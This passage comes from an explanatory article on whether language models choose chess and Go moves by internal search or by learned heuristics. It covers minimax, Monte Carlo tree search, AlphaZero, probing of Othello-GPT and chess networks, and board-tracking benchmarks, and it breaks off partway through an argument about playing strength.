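# Whether language models play chess and Go by internal search or by learned heuristics

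## What search and heuristics mean in a board game

Chess and Go are two-player games of perfect information. Both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and one side's win is the other side's loss. Game engines, the programs that play these games at the highest level, choose moves by generating positions that could arise later and comparing them. A general-purpose language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a neural network trained on a wide range of text to predict the next piece of text. Yet it can often give a sensible chess or Go move without using an engine.

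A language model might choose a move by search, running through possible continuations as an engine does and picking the move that comes out best. It might instead use heuristics, applying patterns learned in training to go straight from the position to a move. It could also combine the two, and much of the difficulty lies in telling the combinations apart. Most of what researchers know about the inside of game-playing networks comes from networks that only play games, which are far smaller than commercial language models. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) explain that chess networks are useful to study because people know how to write a chess engine by hand, and so know what reasoning to look for.

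### The game tree and minimax

Each legal move leads to a new position, from which further moves lead to more positions. Together they form the game tree, with positions as nodes, moves as branches and the current position as the root. A ply is one move by one player. Searching the tree means generating future positions, evaluating them, and passing the values back to the root to choose the current move.

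Take a tree of two plies. The player to move can choose A or B, and the opponent then has two replies to either. The scores, from the first player's side, are these:

| First move | Score after one reply | Score after the other reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Move A offers the best single outcome, +3, but the opponent chooses the reply and will choose the one that leads to −2. Move B can't do worse than 0. Minimax is the rule that builds this reasoning into a calculation. It takes the highest value wherever the first player moves and the lowest wherever the opponent moves:

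$$V(s)=\begin{cases} e(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is a leaf}\\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if the first player moves}\\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if the opponent moves}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is a position, $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and $e(s)$ is the score at the end of a line. Move A has value $\min(3,-2)=-2$ and move B has value $\min(1,0)=0$. The root has value $\max(-2,0)=0$, so minimax picks B. A player who looked only at the best outcome would pick A. One who averaged the two replies would score both moves 0.5 and have no preference.

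No program can follow every line of play in chess or Go to the end. An engine stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this pairing of search and evaluation to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, scored positions with a weighted sum of handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

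That weighted sum is a heuristic, a rule that judges a position from its present features without generating any future positions. In a neural network, the rule is learned. An engine therefore uses both heuristics and search, for different jobs. The Stockfish sum was accurate only in "quiet" positions, those with no captures or checks pending, so the engine ran a small extra search to resolve pending captures and checks before applying the sum. A rule about the present board is most likely to fail in sharp tactical positions, so those positions are also the most useful for testing whether a model searches.

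Engines use alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose the program has worked out that B is worth 0, and then finds the −2 reply to A. It can drop A without looking at the +3 reply, since A can no longer beat B. In Plaat's example, a tree with ten moves per position and six plies has a million leaves, and in the best case alpha-beta needs to visit only about a thousand. The saving depends on trying the strong moves first, so even in a classical engine, guesses about which moves look promising guide the search.

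### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) leans on such hunches more heavily. It doesn't examine all moves to a fixed depth but grows the tree one simulation at a time, and the results so far guide where it grows. Each simulation has four steps:

1. *Selection.* Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest selection score, then does the same at the next position, until it reaches a leaf of the tree built so far.
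2. *Expansion.* It adds the legal moves from that leaf as new branches.
3. *Evaluation.* It estimates how good the leaf position is.
4. *Backup.* It carries the estimate back along the path to the root and updates the record of every move on the way.

In its plain form MCTS evaluates a leaf by playing random moves to the end of the game and noting who wins, the method that *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) uses for comparison with a learned evaluation. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, dropped the random games and used a neural network's estimate instead. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give its selection rule, a variant of a formula with the name PUCT. At each position the program follows the move that maximises

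$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

In this formula, $s$ is the position and $a$ is a legal move. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the simulations that have gone through that move. $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search. $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the move, and $\sum_b N(s,b)$ adds up the counts for all moves $b$ from the same position. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much weight exploration gets relative to the results so far.

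For example, suppose that $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1 and a position has two legal moves. The knight move has a prior of 0.75, eight visits and an average value of 0.1. The pawn move has a prior of 0.25, one visit and the same average. The knight move scores $0.1+0.75\times 3/9=0.35$, and the pawn move scores $0.1+0.25\times 3/2=0.475$, so the next simulation tries the pawn move, although the network gave it a lower prior. If that simulation gives a value of −0.5, the pawn move's average drops to −0.2 and its score to about 0.06. The knight move now scores about 0.36, so the search returns to it.

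During backup, the program adds one to the visit count of each move along the path and recomputes the move's average value. The value changes sign at every ply on the way up because a gain for one player is a loss for the other, as described in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020). (The paper's version also lets $c_{\text{puct}}$ grow slowly with the number of visits.) When the simulations run out, the program chooses a move based on the visit counts at the root. In a match, it plays the move with the most visits.

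In the two-ply example, an even average of the replies could not separate A from B, though the minimum could. MCTS can separate them because it visits replies unevenly. At the opponent's positions the same formula favours replies that are good for the opponent, so a growing share of the simulations through A go to the −2 reply. With nine visits there and one to the +3 reply, A averages −1.5. With nine visits to B's 0 and one to its +1, B averages 0.1. Silver and colleagues see averaging as an advantage for programs with a neural evaluation, whose estimates contain occasional large errors. Averaging over a big subtree tends to cancel those errors, whereas minimax carries the largest one up to the root.

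### Policy and value networks

A policy network gives each legal move a probability. A value network estimates the outcome of the game from a position. Early versions of AlphaGo had one of each. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, have a single network with two outputs, $(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. The probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ supply the priors $P(s,a)$ in the PUCT formula, and $v$ supplies the evaluation at each leaf.

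AlphaZero learns both from games against itself. In training it runs 800 simulations per move, plays a move in proportion to the visit counts, and records the final result. Then it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted result $v$ and the actual result $z$, which is −1, 0 or +1. The second pulls the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities that the search produced. The last keeps the weights small. The network learns to predict the move probabilities that 800 simulations would produce, a better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. A network can therefore hold the results of search in its weights without searching when it plays, so the fact that search produced the training targets does not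 settle whether the trained network searches.

The combination allows a much narrower search than a classical engine needs. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 60,000 chess positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, in a 1,000-game match that AlphaZero won with 155 wins, 6 losses and the rest drawn. They also print the search tree for one position at stages from a hundred to a million simulations. In that position, AlphaZero explored a pawn advance to c6 but eventually played a pawn to d5. A search program leaves this kind of record, so anyone can inspect the branches and their values.

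In the earlier paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues entered the network in a tournament without tree search, having it play whichever move it gave the highest probability. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, against 5,185 for the full program. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, so search made the program much stronger. But the network alone also came within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European Go champion with search, so strong play is poor evidence that a program, including a language model, is searching.

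The paper describes the bare network as playing "without using any lookahead". That is plainly right if lookahead means a program around the network that builds a search tree. It is a separate question whether the layers of such a network can do something like looking ahead on their own. Researchers have studied this most closely in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine modeled on AlphaZero.

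### Layers, heads and the forward pass

Current language models are transformers, and so is the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues examined. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received and leaves the old contents in place:

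$$x' = x+\text{Attention}(x),\qquad x''=x'+\text{MLP}(x')$$

(The equations leave out some rescaling.) The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Later layers can use whatever earlier layers add to it.

The attention part of a layer moves information between positions in the sequence, using several heads that work in parallel. For each position, a head computes a *query*, and for every position it can draw information from, a *key* and a *value*. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies over. In a chess game written as a list of moves, one head might carry information from the token that records a bishop's last move to the position where the model produces the next move. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then applies a learned function to each position separately.

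Leela's input sequence is the board, with one position for each of the 64 squares. Its attention heads can use information from any square, and one pass through the layers gives a probability for every legal move. A language model's input sequence is text, and its heads cannot use information from later tokens.

A forward pass is one run through the model's layers. In a language model, it produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The system picks one token, adds it to the input, and runs the layers again to get the next. A move such as Nf3 may take two or three tokens, so even an answer containing only the move can require more than one pass.

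Every pass uses the same number of layers, so a hard position gets no more layers of computation than an easy one unless the model writes more text before it answers. Each extra token adds another pass, and later passes can use both the token and the activations (the numbers inside the network) computed for it.

### Three places where search could happen

A system built on a language model could search in an outside program, in the model's written reasoning, or within a single forward pass. The phrase "calling a search procedure" means something different in each case.

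A language model can be paired with an outside program that does the searching. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built an MCTS program that sends positions to a transformer of 2.7 billion parameters, trained only on text records of four board games. The transformer returns legal moves and their values, and in one version it also works out the position that results from a move, so no game engine is needed. Ordinary code runs the search loop, keeps the visit counts and selects the next position to send. The combined system certainly searches, but the transformer could answer each query by heuristics alone. The model can also be the one that calls the program, as when a chat model with access to tools sends a position to Stockfish. Stockfish then chooses the move, so the move doesn't show how the model would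 choose unaided.

In a reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its answer, the model has no separate search routine to call. It writes down a candidate move, a reply and a verdict, then may go back and try another candidate. The text serves as both the search tree and the memory. Each step is a prediction, so the model may write an illegal reply, lose track of a piece, or forget a branch that it had already rejected. Schultz and colleagues also trained a model to write out whole search trees in this way, and they call the result "internal search" because no outside controller takes part. Their term covers a single call to the model, which can involve many forward passes, and is distinct from search inside one pass. A trace is also imperfect evidence of search, because the move may have been determined before the model wrote the first word, in which case the written analysis looks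 like search but doesn't affect the choice.

A single forward pass produces no intermediate text and has no loop, so any search within it would have to be done by a circuit, a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Some layers would represent later positions, and layers after them would score those positions and compare the scores. "Calling" this circuit is at best a metaphor, because the same weights act on every input. At most, the circuit would contribute more or less to the output depending on the features of the position. A standard transformer also never runs the same layer twice in a pass, so a step that an engine repeats at each ply would need another copy of the circuitry in later layers for each repetition.

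### What would count as evidence

The definition of search suggests four things to look for:

1. *Successor positions.* The system represents positions that would arise after candidate moves, and not only the present one.
2. *Comparison of branches.* It does so for at least two alternatives and weighs them against each other.
3. *Values passed back.* The judgement of a later position changes the score of the move that leads to it.
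4. *A causal effect.* Altering those representations or values changes the chosen move in the way that the search would predict.

An outside MCTS program meets all four criteria by design. A reader can check the first three by reading a reasoning trace, but checking the fourth requires an experiment, such as editing a verdict partway through the trace and seeing whether the final move changes to match. Checking any of the four inside a forward pass also requires experiments.

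Look-ahead is a weaker property than search. It requires only that the system represent future moves in a way that affects its present choice. A network that represented one promising line (a sacrifice, the forced capture, the mating move) and chose its first move partly because of that line would be looking ahead, but it would be searching only if it also compared that line with others. Evidence for the first and fourth items on the list, without evidence for the second and third, therefore supports only look-ahead.

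It is harder to show that a network uses heuristics, because a good heuristic gives results similar to those of search. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once. Forks are often advantageous, and a network could learn to play them from their geometry alone. Evidence for a heuristic would be a move that follows surface features even when the continuation makes them irrelevant, such as a fork that one unusual reply refutes. But a shallow search could miss the same reply, so such a blunder isn't conclusive. The answer can also differ from one position to another. Jenner and colleagues explicitly do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every state, and they note that people also judge many positions without calculating.

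The two-ply example suggests a sharper test. Suppose an experimenter changes one detail on the board so that the reply worth −2 is now worth +2. The worst case for A rises from −2 to +2, and minimax switches from B to A. A system that searches should also switch, while one that relies on general features of A and B should usually keep its original choice. But a rich enough heuristic might respond to that detail too. A more informative test would be to leave the board as it is and change only the network's internal representation of the reply, if the experimenter can find it.

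### Tools for looking inside a network

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact from a network's activations, such as which piece stands on a square or which move will come two plies later. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A probe with enough capacity may also compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes simple and compare them with probes on untrained networks.

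The *logit lens* feeds the residual stream after a middle layer straight into the network's final output step, skipping the remaining layers. Doing this at each layer gives a series of provisional predictions that show how the preferred move changes from layer to layer. These predictions can mislead where middle layers store information in a form that the output step can't decode. The preferred move can also change without the network comparing two branches. Jenner and colleagues cite evidence that networks of this type tend to add up the results of many shallow circuits and improve their predictions gradually, which would produce the same change from heuristics alone.

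A researcher using a probe must decide beforehand what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require this. It is a second network that learns to represent each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features match concepts a person can name, perhaps a pinned piece or a threatened mate. But the names are the researcher's interpretation, the sum loses some of the activation's information, and a feature that is active in the right positions may still have no influence on the move.

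To establish influence, researchers have to interfere with the computation. *Ablation* switches a component off, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero, and measures how much worse the network performs. A large drop shows that the network relied on the component in that position, but not what the component did. Ablation can overstate a component's importance, because a zero may be a value that the rest of the network doesn't normally receive, or understate it, because other components may make up for the loss.

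*Activation patching* is more precise. The researcher runs the network on two boards that differ in some detail, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and continues the first run. If the preferred move changes, that activation carried information about the detail which the network needed. When the two boards differ widely, almost every activation differs too, and patching can't isolate the relevant ones. Jenner and colleagues therefore looked for changes to a single piece or square that altered a strong network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, because they expected shallow heuristics to mostly ignore such changes. Even then, patching shows where the information is but not what it represents. The activation might encode a future move, the value of a branch, or a subtle feature of the current board.

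## How a language model keeps track of the board

A search builds every later position by applying moves to the current one. If the current position is missing a rook, every later position will be missing it too, and the search will evaluate the wrong positions. An engine avoids this error because its code stores the board and updates it after each move. A language model that receives only a list of moves has to work out the position within its network and, if it searches, also work out how possible future moves would change that position.

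### From a list of moves to a position

Both jobs use the same rule. If $s_t$ is the position after $t$ plies and $m_t$ is the move at ply $t$, then

$$s_t=T(s_{t-1},m_t)$$

where $T$ is the update that the rules of the game prescribe. Applying $T$ to the moves played so far gives the current position, and applying it to a candidate move gives a new branch of the tree.

A chess position includes more than the placement of the pieces. For example, a king that has moved and come back can no longer castle, even though the board looks the same. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) train small networks to output the full position after every move as 75 labels. Sixty-four give the contents of the squares, and the other eleven cover whose turn it is, the castling rights, the move counters and en passant (a pawn capture available only on the next move).

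The list of moves determines all of this, but only indirectly. In Walker and Lyons's notation, d3c4 means that the piece on d3 moves to c4. To identify the piece, one has to find the last move that ended on d3, then the last earlier move that ended on that move's starting square, and so on back to the initial setup. Attention heads can do such lookups, but each lookup may depend on the one before, and a network has a limited number of layers. Training to predict the next move still favours reconstructing the board, because a network that has the position available can rule out most candidate moves.

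### Othello-GPT

The first detailed study of such a board inside a network used Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the earlier ones, without giving it the board or the rules. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc.

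Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised the games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, a quarter of the game tree, and trained again. The error rate rose only to 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read each square from the activations as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong and did little better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong on the trained network, but more than 25% on an untrained one. So the trained network represented the board, though seemingly not in a simple form.

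Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier probes had been trained on the wrong labels. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and it encodes each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move. If one direction in the activations is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours", a positive value means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's turns. A linear probe for "black" has to use the same weights on every turn, so the two cases cancel out. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine, yours, empty" instead, accuracy reached 99.6%, against about 75% with "black, white, empty".

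To find out whether the network uses the board that the probes recover, Li and colleagues altered the activations until their probe reported a different disc on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 test cases the predictions contained on average 0.12 errors, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones. Without the edit, the average was 2.68. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a single addition,

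$$x' = x+\alpha\,p_d$$

where $x$ is the residual stream, $p_d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. Flipping discs this way left 0.10 errors on average. This is strong evidence that the representation feeds into the choice of legal moves.

The finding extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and report that all of them learned the board layout. Because the models were trained on Othello, the result is evidence of what such architectures can learn, but not of what a general-purpose model already contains.

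### One algorithm or many small rules

Empty squares are the easy part of the board to track. Once someone has played on a square in Othello, it never becomes empty again, so the network only has to check whether the square's token has appeared. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads in the first layer that do this. After those heads, a probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy.

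Colour is harder to track because a disc can flip many times in a game. A straightforward program would apply $T$ once per move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and a layer can read only what earlier layers have computed at previous moves, so the network finishes the board for one move too late to use it as the starting point for the next. It has to compute each board largely from the move list, with some help from partial results. This matters for search because a network can hold an accurate current board without containing $T$ as a separate step that it could apply to a candidate move.

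In 2024, a group of researchers tried to reverse-engineer how Othello-GPT keeps track of the board. Their best guess was that it uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board and are usually right. These rules are for working out the present board, not for picking a good move. One of them, found in the first two layers, is roughly that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

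The rule often gives the right answer. For example, if B4 and C4 held discs of the player now to move and D4 held one of the opponent's, the opponent's disc on A4 traps and flips the discs on B4 and C4, so the opponent owns all four squares. D4 needs no check for occupancy because it is one of the four central squares, which are full from the start.

Now suppose that the discs from B4 to E4 all belong to the player to move and F4 is empty. The line does not flip, because no disc at the far end closes the trap. A4 was legal only because it trapped a disc on B5 against one on C6. The rule still applies, and it pushes the network towards the wrong colours for B4 and C4. The researchers found that when the rule misfires, the network takes more layers to reach the right colours, as other rules outweigh the mistake.

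They found a similar arrangement in the step from board to legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. In three of the middle layers, individual neurons picked out about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. But switching off such neurons in layers 3 to 6 (counting from 0) lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average. In the last layer it raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons were lowering the probability of legal moves, perhaps to even out the probabilities among them. A neuron that matches a rule therefore doesn't always make the matching move more likely, and most of the computation is spread over many components.

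Others replied that a parallel algorithm might look like this. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over the squares and runs the same check at each one. If all the checks run at once, there is no loop, and the program looks like a collection of unrelated local tests. On this view, the number of rules matters less than whether a short description generates them all. If the A4 rule recurs in shifted and rotated form around the board, the network may be running one algorithm in the only way that eight layers allow.

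The misfires count against the strongest version of this reply, because an exact algorithm spread out in parallel would not need a rule that ignores who owned the discs on B4 and C4. But an approximate algorithm that refines its answer from layer to layer could well include such a rule, and the researchers could not rule out a single compact algorithm operating alongside the rules. This dispute is about how the network computes the board, so it does not weaken the evidence that the network represents the board internally.

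### Chess models trained on game records

Adam Karvonen extended this work to chess in 2024. He trained transformers on the text of games from the website Lichess, then decoded the state of the board and the skill of the players from the networks' activations. Skill is not recorded in the text of the moves, but it helps with prediction, since a beginner is more likely to leave a piece undefended. The networks were trained to predict the move a player would make, which is often not the best one, so they can use information about skill that a searching program would not need.

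In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the largest version of Karvonen's model, which has 50 million parameters, on the games of individual grandmasters. These copies did better against a weak setting of Stockfish than copies of three similar models whose training games came only from low-rated players. Frisoni and colleagues suggest that Karvonen's model has a richer internal picture of the game. They may be right, but training on stronger players' games would give the same advantage.

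Walker and Lyons tested tracking more directly by training networks to output the board. They counted a prediction as correct only if all 75 labels were right. On human games, their largest networks (35 to 43 million parameters) were correct for at least 99.95% of positions. On random legal games cut to the same lengths as the human games, accuracy fell to between 96.6% and 99.0%. On full-length random games, which are longer, the best network scored around 80%, and another fell to 61.2% from 98.7% on the shortened games. The rules of chess are the same in all three tests, so part of the near-perfect score on human games must come from familiar positions and lengths.

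A search has to examine bad moves to reject them, so a search tree contains many moves that no sensible player would make. Those moves lead towards the kind of position where learned tracking is least reliable, which counts against the idea that a network could search with a board it has learned to track.

Architecture also affected accuracy in these tests. Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one move to the next and so come closer to applying $T$ step by step. At about 3 and 8 million parameters, the recurrent networks were far more accurate. At the largest size, the transformer was almost as accurate as the recurrent networks on human games.

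### Where current general-purpose models go wrong

Commercial models are much harder to examine from the inside, so most of the evidence on them comes from counting illegal moves. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a private leaderboard, records how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal. After one illegal move the model gets a second try, and after another it forfeits. In late 2026, GPT-6 Astra at its high reasoning setting stood at 99.5% over 61 games, and Gemini 4 Argon at its medium setting stood at 99.8% over 36. Written reasoning generally helps:

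| Model | Legal first attempts without reasoning | Legal first attempts with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.2% (54 games) | 100.0% (22 games, medium) |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.1% (59 games) | 99.7% (39 games, high) |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% (68 games) | 99.7% (62 games, high) |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.1% (20 games) | 96.8% (55 games, extra high) |

A language model can also play legally without reasoning first. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that writes no reasoning, chose a legal move on its first attempt 99.6% of the time over 118 games. The chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 47.8% of the time.

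The leaderboard's prompt contains the current position in standard notation and as a text diagram, along with the move history, so these figures do not measure how well a model tracks the board from moves alone. A model that makes an illegal move has either misread the position it was given or read it correctly and misjudged which moves were legal. The rate also covers only the positions that a model reaches. Weak models forfeit early, so a larger share of their moves comes from openings, where familiar patterns help most.

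A small error rate per move adds up over a game. If each move is legal with probability 0.995, independently of the others, a player gets through 40 moves without an illegal one about 82% of the time. Another benchmark, ChessBench, combines the two measures in a score called coherence:

$$\text{coherence}=\text{share of moves that are legal}\times\text{share of games with no illegal move}$$

In the 40-move example, coherence would be about 0.81. The available ChessBench figures are second-hand. They come from an essay of July 2026, *ChessBench* (2026), whose byline is that of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It gives coherence as 0.915 for GPT-5.4, 0.890 for GPT-5.5, 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.764 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.716 for o3. Since neither factor can exceed 1, at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games and 28.4% of o3's contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest playing strength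 of all the models but only the third-best coherence, so staying legal and choosing well are partly separate skills. (The benchmark has no connection with the dataset of the same name that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, released for training chess networks.)

The essay concludes that these models fail to maintain an internal board. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But the list removes both the need to know the position and the need to derive legal moves from it, as the essay acknowledges. Even with the list in the prompt, 27% of moves were illegal, which points to trouble following instructions or formatting the reply. The essay doesn't report the model version or the number of games, so the result is weak evidence. *LLM Chess* (2025) treats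 chess as a test of both reasoning and instruction-following, and found that many leading models struggled to finish games against a weak opponent.

*ChessQA* (2025) tests board tracking more directly by giving a model a starting position and 1 to 15 moves, then asking for the exact resulting position. Separate questions test whether the model can identify the pieces on a given board or list the legal moves. A model that fails only to give the resulting position has trouble updating the board, while one that fails only to list legal moves has trouble with the rules.

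### Why a board is not a search

A model must track the current position to search reliably, but a model that tracks the board does not necessarily search. Li and colleagues generated Othello-GPT's main training games by choosing each move at random from the legal ones, so working out where a move would lead could not improve the network's predictions. The network still learned the board almost perfectly. Editing its representation of the current position changed its moves accordingly, which shows that the representation has a causal effect on them, but these experiments did not involve future positions or comparisons between branches.

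The network does not always need the whole board, even to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked in which layer the network's board was complete and in which layer its list of legal moves was correct. From around move 30, the list was sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board was complete, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Few squares are empty by then and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough.

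Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, whose players were trying to win. They changed the network's representation of one square at a time and measured how much the probability of the predicted move shifted. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as they would for any player with a strategy. This result is consistent with both search and a learned judgement about which positions favour which moves, since both would depend on those squares.

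## Choosing a move from learned patterns

A network must also turn its representation of the position into a move. It can learn during training to predict what a search would find, whereas an engine runs a new search for every move. AlphaZero's network does this in part, since its training targets come from search.

Researchers run the searches, which take a lot of computation, once before training. The network learns to predict their results and can then give an approximate answer in a single forward pass. This is called amortisation, after the accounting practice of spreading one large cost over many years.

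In the earlier two-ply example, a search prefers B to A because the opponent can answer A with a reply worth −2. The training example for an amortised network contains the position and the label "B", but not that reply. If moves like A tend to fail when a piece is undefended or a king is exposed, the network can learn to use that feature to avoid A, which gives it a heuristic derived from search. But it might also learn to work out the reply internally, since that would predict the label too.

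### A chess network trained on Stockfish's verdicts

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well amortisation works in chess. They took 10 million games from Lichess, extracted about 530 million different positions, and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken about 8,864 days without parallel computation.

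Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted each score $c$ into an estimated chance of winning:

$$\text{win\%}=\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}}$$

A lead of one pawn becomes 59%, and a lead of three pawns 75%. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins and trained transformers to predict the right bin from a position and a candidate move. The largest network had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. To choose a move, ordinary code lists the legal moves, runs the network on each, and picks the one with the highest predicted value:

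$$\hat a(s)=\arg\max_a \hat Q_\theta(s,a)$$

Here $\hat Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the average of the network's predicted distribution for move $a$ in position $s$. The code compares candidate moves but never generates a later position, so an opponent's reply can affect the choice only through something the network computes or has learned.

Ruoss and colleagues also tried two other training targets. In the first, the network evaluates positions, and outside code runs it on the position that follows each legal move, which amounts to a one-ply search. In the second, called behavioural cloning, the network receives only the position and learns to predict Stockfish's best move. This is the closest of the three to how a language model answers. Small networks trained by behavioural cloning solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles, compared with 77.5% for those trained to evaluate positions and 83.3% for those trained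 to evaluate moves.

Much of that difference came from the amount of data, since each position provides one best move but about thirty scored moves. With equal numbers of examples, the two kinds of value prediction played about equally well, but cloning was still about 250 Elo points behind. A cloned network learns which move was best but not how bad the others were. A language model trained on game records gets even less information, because the records show the moves people played, which may not be the best ones.

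The main results, along with some players that Ruoss and colleagues included for comparison, were these:

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Elo against Lichess bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | none | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million | none | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million | none | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy output only | none | 1777 | – | 56.1% |
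| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | – | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | none | – | 1755 | 66.5% |

The puzzles come from Lichess, and a player gets credit only for finding the whole winning sequence. The largest network solved nearly as many of them as AlphaZero did with search. In 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level.

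The network's rating against people is almost 600 points higher than its rating against bots. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons. People resign lost games, while bots play on and sometimes avoid losing. The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. A chess master who reviewed some of the games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may exploit more often. The network also remained about 400 points below its teacher in the tournament, and Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a larger network would close the gap.

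Simpler causes explain two other weaknesses that look like failures of planning. A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. The network receives only the current position, so it can't detect an upcoming repetition, and Ruoss and colleagues added code to check for one before each move. The network is also slow to finish games it is winning. In one game, the smallest network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five.

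The training labels explain the dithering. Every forced mate is labeled 100%, however long it takes, and the top bin begins at 99.2%, which by the formula is a lead of about 13 pawns. All crushing moves therefore get the same training target, so training would not favor quicker mates even in a network that searched perfectly to predict these labels. To avoid this problem, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever the network rated all five above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The ratings from play thus include a little outside search, though only in positions that the network had already won.

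### An early surprise from a general-purpose model

The table includes GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct because of a 2023 finding by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who tested language models on chess. OpenAI trained this model on general text and then tuned it to follow instructions. Ruoss and colleagues used Carlini's method of giving the model the game so far in the standard notation for game records, so that the next move was a natural continuation of the text. The model played 181 games on Lichess and earned its rating of 1755 mostly against bots.

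That is respectable club-level play. At the time, Carlini found that the more capable GPT-4 struggled to finish games without an illegal move, so chess skill did not simply follow general ability. The result is now mainly of historical interest, for showing that a text-trained model could play whole games well without a chess engine or written analysis. This led people to ask whether the model was searching internally.

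### The argument from playing strength

The case for internal search often starts from how well a model plays. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The model plays chess at a high level.
2. Most positions it meets are not in its training data, so it can't be recalling stored moves.
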